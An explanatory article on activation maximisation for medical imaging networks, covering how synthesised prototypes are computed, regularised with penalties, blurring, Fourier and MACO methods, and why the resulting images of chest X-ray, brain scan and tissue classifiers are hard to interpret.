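# Activation maximisation in medical imaging: synthesised prototypes of neurons and disease classes, and why they are hard to read

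## What a synthesised prototype shows

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network. A researcher picks one part of the network, freezes everything the network has learned, and alters an input image little by little until the chosen part's output is as large as possible. The final image, called a synthesised prototype, is computed and is not a photograph or scan of a real patient. It shows something that makes that part of the network produce a large output.

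Prototypes from networks trained on ordinary photographs are often recognisable. One for the class "bell pepper" may contain several shiny green pieces of pepper scattered across the image. Recognisable prototypes would also be useful for networks that read X-rays, brain scans and tissue slides. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) notes that some of these networks perform as well as clinicians. But a doctor can learn very little by inspecting the millions of numbers inside them. A legible prototype of "pneumonia" would help to show whether a network had picked up signs of pneumonia or something that merely tends to accompany it. Only a few groups have tried activation maximisation on medical images, and their prototypes are often hard to read.

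### Inside a chest X-ray classifier

A hypothetical network scores chest X-rays for pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The numbers in this example are invented but typical. Each X-ray is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network is convolutional, meaning it processes the grid with small filters.

A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. Suppose one filter is 3 by 3, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The network lays it over a patch of the X-ray, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds up the nine products. The sum is zero over an evenly bright stretch of lung. It is about 3 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 1.5 over a border with dark lung (pixel values near 0.2) on the left and the bright shadow of the heart (near 0.7) on the right. So this filter detects vertical edges that go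 from dark on the left to bright on the right.

A neuron computes this sum at one place in the image, and its activation is the result. Most networks also replace negative results with zero. A channel is the set of all neurons that apply the same filter at different places. Their activations form a map of where in the chest the filter's pattern occurs, which is why many papers call a channel a feature map. A layer is a set of channels that all take the same input. The first layer of this network has 64 filters, so it has 64 channels of about 50,000 neurons each. The second layer's filters take those channels as input instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and deeper layers respond to combinations of combinations.

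Training sets all the weights in these filters, whereas in older systems experts designed the measurements, such as the spikiness of a tumour's border. People therefore need special methods to find out what a given filter detects.

The network's final layer combines the last activations into one raw score per disease, called the class logit. A fixed formula then turns logits into probabilities. In a classifier that scores each finding separately, a pneumonia logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 2 becomes 88%. Activation maximisation can target a single neuron, a channel or a class logit, and "unit" is the general word for any of these targets.

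The last term, the gradient, is a list of slopes, one for every number that could change. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia logit by 0.003, the slope for that pixel is 0.3. During training, the program uses the slopes for the weights to nudge each weight in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe activation maximisation as a similar process in which the weights stay fixed and the program uses the slopes for the pixels to adjust the image.

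### One patient's image, or no patient at all

Most doctors who have seen an explanation of a medical network have seen a heat map. For example, when a classifier gives a patient's X-ray a high pneumonia score, a coloured overlay marks the regions that influenced the score. One simple kind, the saliency map, uses the gradient just described. The program computes the slope of the logit for every pixel of the patient's image once and displays the sizes of the slopes. To make a prototype, it would instead change the pixels slightly in the direction of the slopes, compute the slopes again, and repeat this for many steps.

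Synthesising a prototype and computing a saliency map use nearly the same method. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) did both, generating an artificial image to represent a class and computing a saliency map for a given image and class. A saliency map shows what mattered in a particular image, while a synthesised prototype shows what a unit responds to in general and can be made without a patient's image.

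Reviewers have several names for this distinction, of which "local" and "global" are the most common. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, van der Velden, Kuijf and colleagues (2021) call an explanation local if it accounts for the output on a single input, and global if it describes relationships that the model has learned across the data. Their examples of global explanations include pictures of learned filters. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, repeat another pair of terms, in which "interpretation" maps an abstract class to an example and "explanation" picks out the pixels that contributed to a decision. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, object to this usage because human interpretation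 generally goes the other way, from something concrete like an image to a meaning. They still separate heat maps, which explain individual decisions, from prototypes, which are characteristic inputs.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) tested how a classifier's output changed when parts of an image were covered. For a picture of a dog holding a tennis ball, the network predicted the right breed until the dog's face was covered, then predicted "tennis ball". This local explanation explains the output for one picture well, but it doesn't show what the network's "tennis ball" unit would respond to most strongly, which might be fuzzy yellow-green texture, a curved white seam, or both.

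The same gap matters more in a chest X-ray. If the heat map highlights the base of the right lung, the cause could be a cloudy patch of infected tissue, the edge of a rib or a drainage tube, and the highlighting would look the same in each case. According to Salahuddin and colleagues, the main limitation of heat maps is that they don't show how the marked regions contribute to the prediction, and maps for several classes can highlight the same region. A prototype could in principle fill the gap, because it would have to contain the texture or shape itself, but it cannot establish that this texture or shape drove a particular patient's score.

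A prototype is one pattern that is enough to produce a strong response, but other patterns may do equally well. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responded to both human and lion faces in CaffeNet, a network trained on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet. A prototype of a human face would be correct but would leave out the lion faces. Running the procedure again does not reliably reveal the other patterns, because runs from different random starting images often produce similar pictures.

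### Three things called a prototype

The word "prototype" is confusing in this literature because authors use it for three different objects. A synthesised prototype is the computed image described so far.

Elsewhere a prototype is a typical real image, for instance the pneumonia X-ray that most resembles all the other pneumonia X-rays in a collection. Closely related are the real images that make a unit respond most strongly, and researchers commonly look at the top nine. Real images have one great merit in medicine, which is that a radiologist already knows how to read them. Nguyen and colleagues nonetheless see four problems with relying on them:

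- Someone has to run a large image collection through the network to find the best images for each unit.
- The most informative image may not be in the collection.
- It is hard to boil a large set of images down to one account of what the unit responds to, and the top nine may show only one of several kinds.
- A real image contains many things at once. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the bird may be responsible, or the branch.

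The last problem also arises in X-rays, where a patient with an enlarged heart may also have a pacemaker. Synthesis should help, because the optimisation should add a pacemaker only if it raises the response. Given strong enough built-in assumptions about what images look like, synthesis can also work without the original training images, which is useful when those images belong to patients.

The third object is a stored image part inside a part-prototype network, a type of classifier that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 as ProtoPNet. During training, the network stores characteristic parts of training images for each class. Given a new X-ray, it measures how closely parts of that X-ray resemble the stored ones and computes the class score as a weighted sum of the similarities. Removing a stored part would therefore change the predictions, whereas deleting a synthesised prototype,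 which the researcher makes after training, would not affect the network.

A search of the medical literature for "prototypes" mostly finds part-prototype networks. Van der Velden and colleagues use the term in this sense when they list two papers under that heading, one on breast tissue and one on thyroid ultrasound.

### Where the method came from

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. They had to search for it by trial and error, but with an artificial network, a researcher can compute which change to the image will raise the response.

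Erhan, Bengio and colleagues formulated the search as an optimisation problem in a 2009 report, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and named it activation maximisation. Simonyan and colleagues published their class images four years later. The method reached the public in July 2015, when Google released DeepDream. That program usually started from a photograph and raised the activations of a whole layer at once, which filled the photograph with dreamlike patterns. These images made the technique better known as art than as analysis. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization*, a long illustrated study of the method and of ways to get cleaner pictures. Many papers now use "feature visualization" as another name for activation maximisation.

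### How often medical researchers use it

None of the large reviews of medical imaging gives a count for activation maximisation, so we can only infer that it is rare. Van der Velden and colleagues surveyed 223 papers published up to October 2020, and activation maximisation is not among the 18 entries in their overview of the most frequent techniques.

Their count of zero is too low, however, because they recorded only one visual technique per paper, even when a paper applied several. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019), by Natekar and colleagues, applies activation maximisation to a network that outlines tumours on brain scans, but the survey files it under Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method. Natekar and colleagues remark that activation maximisation "has rarely been applied to segmentation models, especially in the medical domain".

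*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 305 relied on explanations added after training, including 163 that used visualisations, 111 that scored the importance of input features, and 6 that explained by example. Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM account for 73 of the 163 visualisation studies. The review does not count activation maximisation separately, so any study that used it would probably be among the other 90, along with those that used saliency maps and other methods. The review also excludes tissue slides.

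*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 124 studies from 2019 to 2024 and discusses 19 methods individually, none of which is activation maximisation. It does not total the studies by method, and its yearly counts add up to 110 instead of 124, so it is better evidence of what researchers discuss than of exact frequencies.

Salahuddin and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison in their review, which sorts the field into nine families of methods. They cite eleven references for heat maps and two for "internal network representation", the family that covers pictures of what filters have learned. Only one of those two is a medical study. The review is narrative, so it cites examples rather than every study, and its count for this family leaves out at least one relevant case. Couteaux and colleagues used activation maximisation on a network that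 outlines liver tumours in CT scans, but the review places their work in a different family.

The liver study is unusual because its method did not require anyone to read the resulting picture. As the optimisation changed the scan, the researchers measured properties of the tumour outline that the network drew, and inferred that the network was sensitive to whichever properties changed. According to Singh and colleagues, these included brightness and roundness, which agrees with what radiologists know about such tumours.

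Heat maps dominate partly because they are convenient. Singh and colleagues note that free software for them is easy to find and that they work on an existing network without modification. They also apply to the individual patient, who is usually the clinician's concern. But activation maximisation doesn't require modifying the network either, so convenience can hardly be the whole reason. A more basic obstacle, which Salahuddin and colleagues name in their entry for this family of methods, is that the structures and patterns filters learn to identify in medical images are hard to interpret.

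## Setting up and running the optimisation

Activation maximisation takes little computing. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, needed at most 90 seconds per experiment on a 12-gigabyte graphics card. Most of the difficulty lies in a few choices that the researcher makes before the program starts. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the trained network's weights, and switch off anything that behaves randomly during training.
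2. Choose the unit to maximise.
3. Choose a starting image, usually random noise.
4. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
5. Change every pixel slightly in the direction of its slope.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the activation stops rising or the program reaches a fixed number of steps.

A prototype is specific to one set of frozen weights. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier five times on different portions of the data (five-fold cross-validation). To save computation, they made prototypes from only one of the five versions, and the other four might have produced different images.

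### The objective and the update rule

Let x stand for the image, as a list of pixel values, and a(x) for the unit's activation when the network processes that image. The goal is

x* = argmax a(x)

where "argmax" means the x that makes a(x) as large as possible. The program approaches x* by gradient ascent, which applies the same update again and again:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

The last term is the gradient, which has one slope per pixel. The step size η (eta) is a small number that the researcher picks by trial and error. Gradient ascent climbs to a peak reachable from the starting image, but higher peaks may exist elsewhere.

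The edge filter from the chest X-ray example, with −1 down its left column and +1 down its right, shows where the slopes come from. When a neuron with this filter is active, brightening a pixel under the right column by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.01, and brightening a pixel under the left column lowers it by the same amount. The gradient is therefore the filter itself, and repeated updates produce a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right.

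For a deeper unit, the program works backwards from the unit one layer at a time. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* gives the rule for each kind of layer. At a convolutional layer, the program applies a flipped copy of each filter to the slopes. Where a layer has replaced a negative value with zero, the slope becomes zero too. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the whole slope goes to the neuron that supplied that value.

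Setting negative values to zero can stall the procedure. On a uniform grey image the edge filter's sum is zero, so the slope is zero for every pixel and the image never changes. Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, report that some of their prototypes stayed almost uniform. They suggest that the network may have had more parameters than it needed, but an inactive unit could have the same effect. Two easy things to try are starting from a different image and maximising the neuron's sum before the network sets negative values to zero.

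This optimisation needs the model's weights for the backward pass, so a hospital that can only send scans to a vendor's product and receive scores cannot run it. Nguyen and colleagues mention search methods that do not use gradients.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the class logit is 3x₁ + x₂. The slopes are 3 and 1 whatever the pixel values, so with a step size of 0.1, every update adds 0.3 to the first pixel and 0.1 to the second. The pixels grow without limit. If both start at zero, they reach 300 and 100 after 1,000 updates.

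The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the pixel values, as in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λ‖x‖²]

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ (lambda) sets the penalty's strength. With λ = 0.5, the objective becomes 3x₁ + x₂ − 0.5(x₁² + x₂²), and the slopes become 3 − x₁ and 1 − x₂. Starting from (0, 0), the first update gives (0.3, 0.1). The slopes are now 2.7 and 0.9, so the second update adds 0.27 and 0.09, giving (0.57, 0.19). The updates keep shrinking as the image approaches (3, 1), where both slopes are zero.

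| Updates | Pixels with penalty | Logit | Pixels without penalty | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.30, 0.10) | 1.0 | (0.3, 0.1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.57, 0.19) | 1.9 | (0.6, 0.2) | 2 |
| 10 | (1.95, 0.65) | 6.5 | (3, 1) | 10 |
| 50 | (2.98, 0.99) | 9.9 | (15, 5) | 50 |
| 1,000 | (3.00, 1.00) | 10.0 | (300, 100) | 1,000 |

Doubling λ to 1 moves the optimum to (1.5, 0.5). The image has less contrast, but the first pixel is still three times the second. In a real network the slopes change as the image changes, so a different λ can also change the pattern. Step size matters too, because with a step size of 2 the penalised example would jump back and forth between (0, 0) and (6, 2) forever.

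Fixing the image's norm or clipping its pixels also stops the growth. *Learning Shape Features and Abstractions in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis on detecting Alzheimer's disease, states the problem with ‖x‖ fixed. If ‖x‖ is 1, the two-pixel optimum is about (0.95, 0.32), again in the ratio of three to one. Clipping every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 is cruder, because both pixels end at 1 and the picture no longer shows that one matters three times as much as the other.

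A suitable value of λ depends on the form of the penalty, the number of pixels and the size of the unit's activations, so researchers cannot simply copy one from another paper. Natekar and colleagues used about 0.0001 with a squared penalty, while Eitel and colleagues used 10 with a penalty based on absolute values.

### Logit or probability

To get a prototype of a disease class, a researcher can maximise either the class logit or the probability computed from it. The two can give quite different images when the network chooses one class from several. Such a network computes each class's probability with softmax, which divides the exponential of that class's logit by the sum of the exponentials for all classes.

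Suppose a network chooses between pneumonia and oedema (fluid in the lungs), and both logits are 4, so each class has a probability of 0.50. If the optimisation lowers the oedema logit to 0, the probability of pneumonia rises to 0.98, although the image contains no more evidence of pneumonia than before. Raising the pneumonia logit to 8 and leaving oedema at 4 would also give 0.98. So you can't tell from a high probability whether the optimisation added signs of pneumonia or removed signs of oedema.

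Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, recommend maximising the logit for this reason, as do Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. Some experimental evidence also supports this choice. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* reports that maximising the probability gave less striking images, and Gustav and colleagues got their most coherent and recognisable tissue images by maximising the logit.

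The argument for maximising the probability is that a logit can rise because of features that several classes share. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two similar-looking antelopes, the hartebeest and the impala. An image that maximises the hartebeest logit is likely to raise the impala logit too, perhaps even further, so it may not show what is distinctive about a hartebeest. They suggest maximising the softmax probability or its logarithm instead. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports that heat maps for similar classes, such as breeds of dog, looked much alike when computed from the logits but rather different when computed from the probabilities.

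The logit is therefore suited to finding which features raise the network's score for pneumonia, and the probability to finding which features separate pneumonia from oedema in the network. The logit is the better default because its prototype is easier to interpret, but the other classes' logits for the finished image are worth recording too.

Many chest X-ray networks score each finding separately, so the pneumonia probability depends only on the pneumonia logit, and lowering the logits of other findings does not raise it. But the probability still flattens out near 1. At a logit of 0, a small rise in the logit raises the probability by a quarter of that amount. At a logit of 4, the effect is about 14 times smaller, so the probability contributes little to each update while the penalty keeps its full strength.

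### Neurons, channels and class outputs

A neuron in a convolutional network depends on a limited patch of the image. With 3 by 3 filters, a first-layer neuron depends on nine pixels and a second-layer neuron on 25, and the patch keeps growing with depth. The gradient of the neuron's activation is zero for pixels outside the patch, so they keep their starting values unless a penalty changes them.

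*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that tries the method on photographs and chest X-rays, sets the objective for a channel as the sum of its activations over all rows and columns. Summing over all channels as well gives the whole-layer objective used in DeepDream. Channel prototypes tend to repeat one pattern across the image, as the edge filter illustrates. Each border from dark to bright adds to the total, while the network replaces the negative sum at each border from bright to dark with zero, so that border does not lower the total. A field of vertical stripes therefore scores much higher than one edge. Similarly, a channel prototype full of small round spots does not mean that the network needs to find many spots in a patient's scan.

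Maximising the sum of a channel's activations has the same optimum as maximising their average if there is no penalty. With a penalty, a weight λ that works for one will be far too weak or too strong for the other, because the gradient of a sum over 50,000 neurons is 50,000 times larger than that of the average.

A class logit is already a single number, and in most classifiers it depends on the whole image. Its prototype can therefore show how parts are arranged, if the network uses that arrangement.

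Networks that outline tumours give every pixel its own score for each class, so they have no single class logit. Natekar and colleagues averaged these scores over the image to get one number per class when they made heat maps. A researcher could maximise the same average to make a prototype, but Natekar and colleagues chose individual filters inside the network for theirs.

### Units in a vision transformer

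Many recent medical networks are vision transformers. The common model ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It represents each patch by a list of 768 numbers, called a token, and passes the tokens through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention module, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. The final layer computes the class logits from an additional class token, which does not represent any patch.

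Transformer blocks have no convolutional filters, but a position in each token's list of numbers is similar to a channel. Zhu and Cangelosi pick one position, say the 300th, combine its values across all tokens, and optimise the image in the same way as for a convolutional network. Optimising for a class output requires even less change, since both kinds of network have logits.

The readability of the image depends heavily on which list of numbers the researcher picks from. Ghiasi and colleagues got mostly fine-grained noise from the keys, queries and values, the lists that the attention module uses to decide how to mix tokens. They got much more readable images from inside the feed-forward module, which temporarily expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072. They argue that the network squeezes many concepts into the shorter lists, so each number stands for a mixture, while the longer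 list has room to keep concepts separate. This fits their images, but they did not test it directly.

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) also takes its "neurons" from the output of the first of the feed-forward module's two linear layers. Zhu and Cangelosi instead use the states passed between blocks, which have only 768 numbers per token. They found the transformer's pictures more abstract and diffuse than those from convolutional networks. Their choice of unit may partly explain this for the intermediate layers, but not for the class logits, whose pictures were also more diffuse.

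A researcher can also use features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw neurons. This second network represents activations as a few active features from a large set. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people judged such features easier to interpret than raw neurons in all the layers studied. They generally found features in early and late layers easier to interpret than those in middle layers, which often represented abstract things such as the narrow space between two objects. These judgements relied on a different kind of visualisation, modelled on one for language models, so they are only indirect evidence about synthesised prototypes.

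The class token is a less obvious target in the middle of a network. Ghiasi and colleagues kept it separate from the image patches until the last block, and the transformer still classified 78.6% of test photographs correctly, compared with 84.2% normally. The patch tokens evidently held most of the information until then, so for a middle layer of a similar network it makes more sense to sum over the patches.

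### The starting image and the stopping point

The optimisation usually starts from random noise, because noise contains no objects. It can also start from an image of zeros. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used a network trained on photographs with the average training image subtracted, so an image of zeros represented that average. The average was added back after the optimisation.

That last step is harmless for photographs, whose average is a blur. But chest X-rays have similar layouts, so their average clearly shows a spine, two lungs and collarbones. If a researcher adds this average back, or starts from it, the prototype will resemble a chest even if the optimisation added nothing chest-like. It is fairer to inspect the difference between the final image and the average.

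Starting from a real image makes this problem worse. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) started from a photograph of a deer without large antlers and maximised other classes in turn, which added features of those classes to the deer. Such changes can be informative, but they may also be almost invisible. Nguyen and colleagues describe a slightly altered picture of a school bus that a network labelled "ostrich". If the starting image were a patient's scan, most of the anatomy in the result would be the patient's own.

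One run is not enough, because even the same starting image can give different results. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, six runs with identical noise, identical settings and a fixed random seed gave similar but visibly different photograph prototypes.

Published step counts vary widely. Eitel and colleagues used as few as 200 for their brain-scan networks, Ghiasi and colleagues used 400, Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000, and Gustav and colleagues used 8,192. These numbers are hard to compare because the update rules differ. Ghiasi and colleagues, for example, used Adam, which adjusts the step for each pixel according to its recent slopes, and gradually reduced the overall step size from 0.1 to zero.

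It is more useful to plot the objective during the run and stop when it levels off. In the thesis this happened within 2,000 steps for photographs, and Gustav and colleagues consistently saw it by 8,192 steps. A researcher can also stop at a chosen activation, and the highest activation among real images is a sensible reference point. Qin and colleagues describe stopping when the image is free of noise, but this depends on the viewer's judgement, and some runs may never produce such an image. A level curve means that the optimisation has finished, but the picture may still be unreadable.

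### Adapting the procedure to medical scans

An X-ray has one grey channel, while networks trained on photographs expect red, green and blue. The thesis solves this by changing the first layer to accept a single channel. Another solution is to copy the grey image into all three channels. The optimisation must then work on a single grey image and copy it at every step, or the three channels will diverge and the prototype will be in colour. The slope for a grey pixel is the sum of its three colour slopes. If those are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, they add up to zero and the pixel doesn't change, whereas optimising the channels separately would make it redder.

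A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner can image the same brain with several settings, called sequences, which make different tissues bright. Natekar and colleagues' tumour networks take four sequences stacked as channels, so each prototype consists of four grey images that have to be read together. In a patient, all four images show the same anatomy, but the basic objective doesn't require this of a prototype. The optimisation can therefore produce an edge in one image and leave the other three blank at that spot.

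The equations are the same for three-dimensional scans, except that sums over a channel also run over depth. Eitel and colleagues used brain volumes of 182 by 218 by 182 points for one network and slices of 140 by 192 pixels for two others, and concluded that the method is easy to convert to 3D. Natekar and colleagues stayed with 2D because they doubted that 3D results would be meaningful slice by slice. Both can be right, because a 3D prototype can be easy to compute but hard to read. A full volume has about 7.2 million values to optimise, about 270 times as many as one of the 2D slices, and a structure that runs through 30 slices may look like an unremarkable blob in each.

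Intensity scaling is easier to overlook. Before an image enters a network, software usually subtracts a mean μ from each value and divides by a spread σ:

x′ = (x − μ)/σ

Miao and Matveev normalised the inputs to their photograph classifiers with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which turns black (0) into −1 and white (1) into 1. Gustav and colleagues used the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet photographs, so their red channel runs from about −2.1 to 2.2. Eitel and colleagues scaled their brain scans to between 0 and 1.

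A squared penalty pulls every value towards zero, so its effect depends on which of these scales is used. Zero is black on the brain-scan scale, mid-grey on Miao and Matveev's, and the average colour of ImageNet photographs on Gustav and colleagues'. That last colour has no special meaning on a pink and purple tissue slide. The scales also determine which values are possible. The 3 in the two-pixel optimum of (3, 1) would be brighter than white on any of them. One solution is to make the scaling the first step of the network, so that the program optimises ordinary intensities and can check at any time whether they are in the range of a real scan.

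Image size should normally match the size used in training. For photographs, the thesis tried a larger canvas, 768 by 768 pixels instead of 224 by 224, and ran 10,000 steps instead of 2,000. The prototypes then showed many views of an object, such as whole lemons beside cut slices. The thesis attributes the variety of views to the larger canvas and the richer detail to the extra steps, but it changed both settings at once.

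A larger canvas would also distort the physical scale of a medical image. Each pixel in Gustav and colleagues' tissue images covers 0.5 micrometres, so a prototype 224 pixels wide represents 112 micrometres of tissue. A white blood cell about 8 micrometres across should be about 16 pixels wide, so a pathologist can judge whether a dark dot is the right size to be one.

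## Keeping the image plausible without hiding the model's faults

Without any constraint, activation maximisation usually produces an image that looks like static. Nguyen and colleagues show one that CaffeNet labels "bell pepper", though no person would recognise a pepper in it. The unit does respond strongly to the static, so the optimisation has worked. To get a readable prototype, a researcher has to restrict the images that the optimisation can produce, and any restriction rules out some images that excite the unit. If a network has learned to score pneumonia by a hospital's text label in the corner of the X-ray, a strict enough restriction can keep that label out of the prototype and hide this fault.

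### Why the unconstrained image is noise

An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, and the optimisation can change all of them at once. Suppose the slope of the pneumonia logit is about 0.01 in size at every pixel, but positive at some pixels and negative at their neighbours. If the program changes every pixel by only 0.02 in whichever direction raises the logit, and the slopes stay about the same, the logit rises by 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 10. That takes the probability of pneumonia from 50% to 99.995%.

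Now suppose the program instead adds a cloudy patch by brightening a square of 40 by 40 pixels by 0.2. All 1,600 pixels change in the same direction, so the positive and negative slopes mostly cancel. If the average slope across the patch is 0.002, the logit rises by only 0.64. Static raises the logit much more for the same amount of pixel change, so gradient ascent produces static.

Training does little to stop a network from responding to static. Real images contain hardly any, so these responses cause few errors for training to correct. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) connect the static with adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that flip a network's prediction. They note that networks trained to resist such changes produce less static.

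### Penalties and small image operations

The squared penalty from the two-pixel example stops pixel values from growing without limit. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes the typical result as a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour. The penalty does not prevent static, because it treats every pixel separately. A 4 by 4 checkerboard of 0s and 1s has a squared penalty of 8, and so does a 4 by 4 square whose left half is 0 and right half is 1.

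Total variation does distinguish them. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ |x(i, j) − x(i+1, j)| + |x(i, j) − x(i, j+1)|

The checkerboard has 24 pairs of neighbours and every pair differs by 1, so its total variation is 24. In the half-and-half square only four pairs differ, so the total is 4. Subtracting total variation from the objective therefore favours smooth areas with few borders.

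The total variation penalty also penalises small details more heavily per pixel than large ones. One bright pixel on a dark background has a total variation of 4, while a bright square of 10 by 10 pixels has 40, or 0.4 per bright pixel. On a mammogram, clusters of tiny calcium specks can be a sign of cancer. A prototype made with a strong total variation penalty might leave them out even if the network relies on them.

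Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect:

x ← blur(x) + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

According to Fel and colleagues, blurring and similar smoothing methods also suppress real fine structure, including edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths areas but preserves strong edges, reduces the problem. Another option is to blur the gradient instead of the image. Fine detail can then still build up if it is present in the gradient consistently over many steps, but random detail does not.

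With jitter, rotation and scaling, the program randomly shifts, turns or resizes the image before each step, so the image has to excite the unit on average over all these versions. If a fine checkerboard moves sideways by one pixel, every dark square lands on a bright one and the gain turns into a loss, whereas a broad shadow is almost unchanged by the same shift.

Randomly resizing, shifting or rotating the image during optimisation can hide a network's use of size, position or orientation. An enlarged heart, for example, is diagnosed by its size. If the program repeatedly resizes the image by large factors, the optimisation will favour patterns that activate the unit at any size, and the prototype will show little about how large a heart has to be to count as enlarged. Shifts of a few pixels and small rotations are less risky. Other researchers have designed penalties specifically for chest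 X-rays or compared regularisers on brain scans.

These constraints all act on small neighbourhoods, so they do not make the whole image coherent. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible explanations for the scattered pieces in a bell pepper prototype. The network may have learned only the pepper's shiny green skin, not its shape. Or it may have learned the shape, but changing pixels one by one makes it easier to add more skin than to assemble a whole pepper. Researchers have tried to make prototypes more coherent by concentrating the changes near the centre of the image, or by generating a small image first and then enlarging it. Neither method shows which explanation is right.

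### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made a further change in *Feature Visualization*. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, some broad and some fine. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its contrast, and a phase, which sets where its bright stripes fall. The program adjusts the numbers describing these waves and converts the result back into pixels:

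x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

Here z holds the wave coefficients, F⁻¹ converts them into an image, and the weights w make the broad waves count for more. A step of a given size in z therefore changes broad shapes more than fine texture, so the optimisation reaches different images first. Every image is still possible, because any pattern of pixels has some z that produces it.

In practice this method also needs many random transformations. Fel and colleagues write that Olah and colleagues used at least a dozen for VGG, a convolutional network from 2014, and that no number of transformations is enough for modern networks. To show why, they used a vision transformer to make ten prototypes for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average the prototypes contained far more fine detail than real photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in VGG.

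MACO ("magnitude constrained optimization") treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the magnitude of each wave at its average in real photographs and optimises only the phases. The prototype therefore has the same mix of broad and fine patterns as an average photograph, and the program can only decide where they go. The idea comes from experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two random operations, cropping and added noise.

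Fel and colleagues recruited 174 participants online to test whether the images help people. Some participants first saw prototypes for one class output, while others saw none. Everyone then saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and had to pick the copy that would activate that output more. People who had seen MACO images did significantly better than people who had seen images from the older Fourier method. The older images gave no significant advantage over seeing no prototypes.

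The same paper shows that prototypes kept closer to real photographs activate the model less strongly. Their average logit was about 5 with cropping and noise switched on, 8.2 without cropping, and 11.7 without either. Fel and colleagues also warn that revealing a spurious feature may require an image whose spectrum differs from that of a natural image.

Prototypes of X-rays would need magnitudes taken from X-rays, because photographs have a different mix of patterns. Even then, fixing the magnitudes could make the prototypes misleading. The broadest "wave" is the image's average brightness, so fixing every magnitude also fixes the overall brightness. Fluid or infection makes a lung look whiter, but a prototype could not show that a network responded to an X-ray being whiter all over. Every prototype would also contain an average amount of fine texture, whether or not the unit responds to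 any.

### Matching real images instead of maximising

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match the activations of real images instead of maximising activation. They choose reference images, such as random training photographs of a class, and record how strongly each channel in a few layers responds to them. They then optimise a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. The program compares the two distributions by sorting both sets of activations and comparing the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. If a texture covers a tenth of a typical photograph, an image that repeats it everywhere has too many high activations and scores badly.

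Researchers tested images from several methods on ResNet50, a common convolutional network. They also gave the images to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, as a rough test of whether the class is recognisable.

| Source of the images | ResNet50 names the right class | CLIP names the right class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
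| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not given | 69.1% |

DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics, shows that one network can classify an image with high confidence when another cannot recognise it. The 58 participants in a study also rated VITAL's images higher and described them more accurately. MACO's low scores are harder to interpret, because Fel and colleagues had found that several other networks recognised more than 90% of the MACO images they made from a related network, ResNetV2. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, which may explain part of the gap.

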